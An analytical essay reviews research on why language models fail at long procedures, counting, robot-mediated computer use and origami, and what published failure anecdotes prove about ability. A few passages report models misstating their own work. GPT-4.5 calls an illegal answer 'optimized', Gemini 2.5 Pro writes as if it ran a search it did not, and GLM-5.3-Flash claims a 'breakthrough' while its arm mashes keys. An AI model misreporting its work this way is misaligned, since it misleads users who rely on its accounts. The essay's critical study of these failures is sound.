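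Other failures had more to do with how the model replied. Nemotron 3 Nano often wrote too many steps for short procedures and too few for long ones. Replies with no readable answer made up 28.8% of failures on 5-step procedures and 43.1% on 95-step procedures.

The prompt may have caused some of this. It required models to show every intermediate step but also stated that the output "must contain only the tagged answer", and the program scored the first tagged answer. For the example above, Olmo 3 7B replied with 42, the prompt's example of the format. The appendix also shows the model working through that problem correctly and reaching 8. Its average of 2.0% probably reflects when it gave its answer more than how well it can add and subtract. GPT-OSS-120B rarely showed any steps and still had the best average.

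### The dispute over long puzzles

Researchers already disagreed in 2025 about whether failures on long procedures show an inability to reason. In June, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models that reason in text before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle. In one of these, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves.

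On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models are limited in following logical steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the tests had caused many of the failures. Listing a move takes about 10 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues had allowed at most 64,000. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three,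 yet the models lost marks for not finding one.

Both objections are right about those items, but they don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Models began to fail Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid a tediously long list. In some outputs, the model did stop early and give that reason. But it is a poor explanation for early wrong moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet went wrong before move 50 with 12.

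Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded, so they evidently knew the method. But writing the program is a different task from making 32,767 moves without a slip, which is what the models had failed to do when the prompt gave them the method. In practice, the difference matters only if the model can't run the program.

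### What later experiments found

Later work mostly supports a view between the two, that models know what to do but make mistakes doing it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made the knowledge and the plan as simple as possible. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Without reasoning in text, Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of getting every total right dropped below 50% within 15 words.

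The model's accuracy on each new word also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the totals in the conversation with wrong ones. They judged each update by whether it followed from the previous total, so an earlier wrong total didn't by itself make a later update count as a mistake. Models still made more new mistakes when their earlier replies contained more wrong totals, which means that mistakes in such a task aren't independent.

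Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness, and they completed many more steps. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 in a single reply, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All three models are from 2025, and their results differ so widely that a fixed limit on the length of procedure models can follow seems unlikely.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, returned to Tower of Hanoi and gave models an explicit rule for choosing every move. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves. They attribute the fall to tiny errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of the earlier text, which build up until the model writes a wrong token.

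Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Accuracy stays close to 1 on short tasks and then drops. If the error rate were constant, accuracy would decline from the first step. Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. They found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the data badly, while their own formula fitted almost all of it. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once they made the model use one fixed method.

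A good fit supports the idea that errors accumulate, but it doesn't prove that attention is the cause. Averaging also still plays a role. If I set q to 2 and match the 63% that Panda and colleagues found at 5 steps, the formula predicts only about 0.3% at 95 steps.

The account did lead to a useful remedy. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place before multiplying, it outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and asks for both the moves and the resulting positions. This separates two further kinds of error, choosing the wrong move and choosing the right move but recording its result incorrectly.

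The debate has continued with newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine kinds of puzzle and models including GPT-5 Pro, still reports that performance on Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply when the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of.

### Losing count

Counting is about the simplest procedure, since its only step is to add one. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan reported how far 126 versions of language models could count without tools. They showed each model a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many letters it contained. They began with about 32 letters and moved to longer rows while the average error stayed below 5% of the row's length.

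Each model's answers were usually exact up to a limit far below the amount of text it could take in. Beyond that limit, the answers jumped to round numbers, most often 500, rather than drifting gradually. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 letters, then kept answering 60, and later 100. Dai and Fan examined this model's internal activity and found a pattern that tracked the count and disappeared at the point where the answers went wrong.

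Reasoning in text used several times as many tokens but raised the limit only slightly, and sometimes lowered it. This seems to conflict with the long runs that Sinha and colleagues saw. The results probably differ because their models received distinct words and could write down a total after each one, while a model that loses its place in a row of identical letters has no distinct item to help find it again.

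Dai and Fan conclude that models can't reliably execute even simple rules, but their test doesn't support so broad a claim. People also lose their place in a long row of identical letters unless they mark them off, and a model with access to tools could count them with one line of code. GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question, while the same amount of irrelevant code did less harm. An agent that has to keep a tally while solving problems would do well to store it outside the model.

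### Using a computer through a robot

Arithmetic and counting don't require sight or physical movement. In November 2026, Ma, Liu and colleagues tested in *ROSWORLD* what happens when a model that can do a job on a computer has to physically press the keys. They chose 40 tasks, such as editing a document or changing a setting, most of which leading models could already do. The models were given goals rather than steps, but a model that completes a task through direct software control has shown that it can work out the steps itself. With direct software control, the five models each completed between 31 and 39 of the tasks.

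They then attempted the same tasks through a simulated robot with a simulated keyboard and mouse. They saw the screen only through cameras and had to specify every movement. One version of the robot had a single arm with a rigid probe, and the other had two arms with hands. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 40.

| Model | Probe | Hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 16 |
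| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 |

Of the 96 successes with the robot, 95 were on tasks that the same model had completed by software. When a robot run got far enough to compare, the model usually followed the same route as it had with software, often replacing mouse clicks with key presses. Missing knowledge therefore explains very little of the gap.

The most common fault was a press that didn't register, which happened in 27% to 32% of the GPT models' attempts and 40% to 70% of the other models'. With the probe, most of these presses touched nothing. The model may have misjudged where the key was or how far to move, and the keyboard's record looks the same in both cases. Hands can hold down one key while pressing another, which a single probe can't do, but they have more parts that can hit something by accident. In one run, a right hand struck Y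 instead of U, so the command Ctrl+U became Ctrl+Y. In a run with the probe, GLM-5.3-Flash reported a "breakthrough" in controlling the arm while the arm's forearm was lying on the keyboard, pressing keys 35 times.

Task length also contributed, because each action took many more decisions with a robot than by software. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 8 decisions per completed task by software and 33 with either version of the robot. Most failed runs used up all 100 allowed decisions. Allowing more would probably have helped only a little, since the last 20 decisions added just two completed tasks with each version of the robot. The weaker models spent much of that time repeating the same failed press.

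The experiment uses no physical robot. A person restricted to the same camera views and numerical movement commands might also struggle, and testing a few people this way would show how much of the gap comes from the controls.

### Folding paper with and without an instructor

*Origami as a Real-Image Benchmark for Procedural State-Transition Reasoning* (2026), also from November, studies a task closer to following household instructions. Its dataset, OrigamiTrace, has photographs and written instructions for every step of 348 origami designs. Checkers made sure a person could get from each photograph to the next by following the text.

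Each test covered up to ten consecutive folds from one design. The model saw the photographs and instructions and had to write a command for a folding simulator. A person judged whether the command was right. If it was, the model went on from the correct state of the paper. If not, it got two more tries before the test ended. Unlike with real paper, a slightly crooked fold therefore couldn't spoil the next one.

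In a second version, the model couldn't see the procedure. A human instructor explained one fold at a time, answered questions and commented on failed attempts, but couldn't write the commands. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three models, were as follows:

| Measure | With the procedure | With an instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted folds right first time | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Failed first tries later corrected | 38.2% | 50.9% |
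| Attempted folds completed | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| All planned folds completed | 34.1% | 40.3% |
| Whole tests completed | 22.7% | 25.6% |

The planned folds include those that the model never reached because the test had already ended, so the 34.1% understates its ability at a single fold. The 76.1% is a better measure. Tests averaged 7.2 folds, so if every fold had a 76.1% chance of success, the model would have completed about 14% of tests (0.761^7.2), which is fewer than it did. As with the arithmetic, the actual rate is higher because it averages over easy and hard items. The two smaller models, from Google's Gemma family, completed fewer than 4% of tests in either version, and mostly failed on the individual folds.

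The instructor mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol recover from mistakes. The model's first tries were no better than in the version without an instructor, where it received only a fixed message after a mistake, but it corrected half of its failures instead of just over a third. The gain in whole tests was just 10 out of 348, which could be chance, and the instructor was also the person judging the commands.

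Spoken guidance seems to have been a poor substitute for pictures on the hardest folds. Across the three models, when a model asked the instructor about a fold, it completed that fold 21.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the same folds with photographs and text. On folds where it asked nothing, the instructor raised success from 56.4% to 64.8%.

A wrong command could come from misreading the paper, misunderstanding the fold or not knowing how to express it in the simulator's format. The checkers' work shows that a person can follow the instructions when folding by hand, but not that a person could describe every fold in simulator commands. Having people write the commands from the same photographs would help separate these causes.

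## What published failures can prove about a model's abilities

Most people hear about AI failures through single conversations that someone found surprising enough to post, as with the car wash question. In April 2025, Kaj Sotala published about a dozen such cases in the LessWrong post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. Sotala considers them strong evidence that language models won't reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle any kind of unfamiliar problem) without new breakthroughs.

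In one case, five models had to solve a sliding puzzle in as few moves as possible. Six named pieces sat on a three-by-three grid, and each could move up, down, left or right into an empty square. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently double-checked its solution several times, but its seventh move slid the piece called Snake into a square that Flower already occupied. When Sotala asked about that move, Claude reworded the description and kept the illegal move. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 called its 30-move answer "carefully reasoned and optimized".

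The shortest solution takes 15 moves. Each move shifts one piece by one square. Three of the pieces have to travel at least two squares and the other three at least three, so every solution needs at least 15 moves, and an online solver found one of that length. The answer of 30 can't be the length of any legal solution, because every legal solution has an odd number of moves. A piece that takes a detour has to come back, so detours add moves in pairs.

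In another case, Sotala told models to coach a user, asking exactly one question at a time and keeping each reply to one paragraph. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 kept asking several questions at once, as did every GPT model up to GPT-4o. A more forceful prompt, which told the model to stop writing once its answer contained a question mark, didn't fix the problem in the GPT models. GPT-4.5 seemed to follow the rule in one brief test. The post gives no counts, although the complaint is about consistency. A model that followed the rule in 90% of its messages would complete a 20-message conversation without a mistake only 12% of the time, so a user could fairly call it unable to follow the rule even though most of its messages did.

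### Whether later success can count for nothing

Sotala argues that the models had already trained on a great deal of similar material, and that if this didn't prepare them for tasks this simple, they will probably fail at anything truly new. In Sotala's view, a little training would fix each failure, and the developers might provide it as soon as they read the post, so later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" that models had become more general.

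Counting failures while ignoring successes sounds unfair, and for any single test it would be. Let H be the hypothesis that language models can't generalise. The probability of H before a test is the average of its probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely the results are:

P(H) = P(fail) × P(H | fail) + P(pass) × P(H | pass)

If a failure raises the probability of H, a success must lower it. Suppose someone gives H a 50% probability, and thinks a model would fail the puzzle 80% of the time if H is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A failure then raises the probability of H to 67%, and a success lowers it to 25%.

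The "zero evidence" claim still holds despite this objection, because developers can train on a puzzle once it is published. A model would then probably pass whether or not it can generalise, so passing would be weak evidence that it can. But a success still has to count if the developers couldn't have prepared for the task, and one came soon after the post. OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle for a commenter by writing and running a search program. It wasn't among the five models originally given the puzzle, but it already existed when Sotala wrote the post, so the post can't have been in its training data.

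### The replies and the newer models

Other commenters reported that OpenAI's next models, o3 and o4-mini, also found the 15-move answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search method and wrote as if it had run the search, but reported 23 moves. Months later, GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe the same way o1 had in one of the collected cases, but with reasoning turned on, it blocked the trap and won.

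Several replies pointed out that people have similar weaknesses. Students who learn to solve a puzzle often fail to apply the solution when the names and pictures change. One commenter tried the sliding puzzle using only written text, as a model would, and repeatedly lost track of the pieces, once confusing the current arrangement with the target. These comparisons make the wrong moves less damning, but they don't excuse Claude's failure to see an illegal move when someone pointed to it, since the commenter found and corrected such mistakes.

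Another reply compared the failures to optical illusions, which are striking but don't show that human vision is broken. Sotala thought the failures were closer to the core of how models reason, but admitted this was only a strong intuition from long use. A third reply was that people have often named something language models can't do, and then the next generation of models has done it. The answer was that people also keep wrongly announcing that the latest model has overcome these problems.

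The discussion did change Sotala's mind on one point. Sotala had been 70% confident that models trained to reason at length wouldn't change the overall picture, but edited the post to lower this to 30% at most.

The post also predicted that models would keep improving on benchmarks, and on mathematics and programming, "while failing to produce much in the way of novel results". The part about novel results has turned out wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among AI's recent achievements. The prediction that models would generalise poorly outside subjects with checkable answers is harder to judge, and results in mathematics can't settle it.

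### What one failure establishes

One failure proves that the model can fail in that way under those conditions. This refutes a claim that it never does, and is sometimes enough to act on. For example, a person can decide to check a model's instructions for lighting a gas stove without knowing how often such instructions are wrong.

A single failed attempt is very weak evidence of how often the model fails. The usual 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, because it excludes only the rates that would give a failure on that attempt less than a 2.5% chance. A single success is just as uninformative. Gemini 3 Pro's one successful run on the coffee task is compatible with a failure rate of up to 97.5%.

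Even 20 attempts without a failure leave room for a fairly high rate. The largest failure rate r that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − r)^20 = 0.05

which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This is a one-sided bound. The two-sided convention behind the 2.5% would give 17%.

These calculations also assume that someone decided to report the result before seeing it, but people usually decide to publish a failure after seeing it. If a thousand people each try a task on which a model fails 1% of the time, about ten will get a failure worth posting. Twenty people trying a task with a 50% failure rate would also produce about ten posts. Readers can't tell the two situations apart without knowing how many people tried. ChatGPT alone receives more than 200 million how-to messages a day, so an error that happened once in a million messages would still produce about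 200 examples daily.

The sliding puzzle is better evidence than a single failure because all five models got it wrong. If they were a random sample, the same kind of interval would put the share of models that fail it at 48% or more. But the first failure may have been the reason for trying the other models, and leaving it out lowers the bound to 40%. Even the lower bound depends on which models were chosen, as o1's success on the puzzle shows.

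Repeating the same prompt doesn't show why a model fails. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the model may have failed through random variation in its output, ambiguous wording, or a scoring program that misread the answer. It recommends looking for a consistent pattern across groups of similar items before concluding that the model lacks a capability.

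### Performance and ability

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of anxiety, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these examples to show that performance can understate or overstate competence. It observes that people who study language models almost always worry that a success overstates a model's competence, and rarely that a failure understates it.

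Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that any comparison between people and machines should equalise the superficial constraints on showing what they know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in experiments may get instructions and practice trials while models have to answer without them. It also describes models that can't reply in the format a test requires, but reveal the relevant knowledge in the probabilities they assign to different continuations. Output limits similarly constrained the models that ran out of room while solving Tower of Hanoi.

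Counting the letters in "strawberry" is a well-known example. A model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore treats mistakes on this task as closer to a limit of perception than of thought. That view is reasonable but needs testing, because someone could blame any failure on the conditions. If the chunks are the problem, the failure should disappear when the model receives the letters separately. Dai and Fan separated the letters in their rows with commas, and models still lost count of long rows, so chunking can't fully explain failures to count.

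In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin define a capability roughly as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A lucky success therefore doesn't show that a model has a capability, and a failure counts against it only if the model was really attempting the task.

Elicitation means using prompts and tools to get a model to try. In one conversation, Sotala asked Claude how it would approach sliding puzzles in general before giving it the actual puzzle. Claude named a suitable algorithm, and when it received the puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, this is some evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the capability all along, though one success doesn't establish that the model was reliable.

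A prompt can also supply part of the ability it is meant to reveal. Asking about the method first was a mild hint, because it didn't name the algorithm. If the prompt had named it, the success would mainly have shown that Claude could carry out a given method. Someone who types in the puzzle without the extra question still gets the wrong answer. Sotala was right to report that as a failure of the model in ordinary use, but it was weak evidence of what the model couldn't do.

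### Asking the model what went wrong

People who catch a model making a mistake often ask it why, and the answer usually sounds plausible. In one case, Claude was helping to plan a story about federal agents with police powers and suggested that the agents pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital. When Sotala pointed out that they could use their own authority, Claude said it had been "caught up" in clichés about undercover work. Sotala finds this description apt, but notes that a model's explanations of its behaviour "don't really mean anything".

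That caution is justified because the model writes its explanation after being told there was a mistake. Anyone who read the conversation could have come up with the undercover clichés, so the explanation isn't evidence that the model has special access to the cause. One check would be to show the same conversation to a different model. If it gives the same explanation, the first model's account adds no information about the cause.

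Models also sound as confident when defending wrong answers as when defending right ones. In the 2024 study discussed next, Claude 3 Opus wrote that its "logic holds up" and Command R+ called its conclusion "straightforward and clear", but both had given wrong answers to a problem that children could solve.

A failure is more informative when someone changes the suspected cause and checks whether the mistake goes away. In one case, Claude discussed how toddlers think, then wrote a story in which a two- or three-year-old thought like an older child. When it was given the finished story and asked to make the narration suit the child's age, it had no trouble. So it had some idea of how toddlers think, but something about writing a new story kept it from using that knowledge.

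### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) criticised studies that reported failures without controlling the conditions, and aimed for a better-controlled test using one short problem: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different numbers and ran each version at least 30 times for every combination of model and prompt type.

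GPT-4 almost always answered correctly when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Two people who each tried one version could have posted opposite conclusions about the same model, and repeating their own prompts would only have made them more confident. Sixty wrong answers in a row indicate a failure rate above 95%, but only for that wording.

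According to the preprint, nothing relevant differs between the versions. The numbers change and two versions mention the sisters first, but a person wouldn't find any of them harder. Adding a sentence stating that Alice is female raised average scores, although the word "she" had already made that clear.

Control questions helped narrow down the cause. Models were nearly always right about how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original. The models could therefore probably add, read the numbers and tell that Alice is a girl. On the versions they often got wrong, their most common answer was M, which leaves Alice out, so a majority vote over many attempts would have given the wrong number.

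The later version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), also tested what happens after a problem becomes public. The researchers released their problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, solved all four versions of it almost every time but scored far lower on an unpublished problem about Alice and her brother Bob. To see whether exposure to the published problem could have caused this, Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of it. The model's score rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions, but it still did badly on the unpublished problem.

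This supports the claim that success on a published task may prove little. It doesn't establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trained on the problem, and there were only weeks for that to happen. According to the preprint, the older Claude 3 Opus also did badly on the problem with Bob, so that problem may be harder for Claude models.

Models that reason at length did much better on average, but most of them still varied widely in accuracy between versions of a related problem about friends. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. All of these models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that their problems are too similar to one another. The stronger models often reached the right answer by correct steps, so the researchers don't conclude that models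 can't reason. Comparing versions of a problem, as in the paired tests of the car wash question, shows what a model's answers depend on.

### An exam made from failures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) turns the kind of failure people share online into a systematic test. Kelly and colleagues studied popular posts about models' mistakes and wrote similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question and kept only those that also caused a failure. The exam has 136 families of four questions each.

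They ran 18 models six times on every question. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single mistake in six therefore reduces a question's score from 1 to 1/3. Multiplying the scores of the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers in a family are right. The table shows the results for the five best models, in percent. The last column is a calculation of what each would have scored if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

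| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 answers in a family | All 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 49 |

The five models average 85.8% when all 16 answers have to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try, but by 29.4 points on this stricter measure.

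Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the underlying ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. Their evidence that models have the ability is that nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. That is a very low standard, because a model could fail three of the four questions every time and still meet it. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest a different reading, since it scored almost the same on one try as on four and so must get nearly all questions either always right or always wrong. It gets about 2% of the questions wrong more or less every time. If a user posted one of those failures, others could reproduce it, though the model would probably answer correctly if the question were changed slightly.

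Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from answers that varied between runs. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined. That variant may be harder in some way its writers didn't notice.

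The scores aren't failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model available at the time had failed. The questions date from between May and July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models came out after they were finished. The best of these newer models answered nearly every question correctly on one try. Because the questions were new and unpublished, these successes count against the idea that models only pass tests they have trained on. They also show how quickly a published failure can go out of date.

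The exam also gives some indication of causes. A model judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and a second judge agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. Only 8% of wrong answers came from solving a familiar version of a puzzle, or accepting a false premise, instead of reading the details. This category is close to Sotala's favoured explanation, that models apply stereotyped patterns without looking at the problem. The 8% share would probably be higher for text alone, since more than half of the exam's questions include an image.

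When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for whole families fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A failure on a text puzzle at a low reasoning setting is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do, while a failure to read a picture is more likely to persist when the model reasons more.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Without tools, they correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, which is lower than the five best models scored on the whole exam. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. The participants didn't answer the variants or repeat any question, so we don't know how often a careful person would get all 16 answers right.
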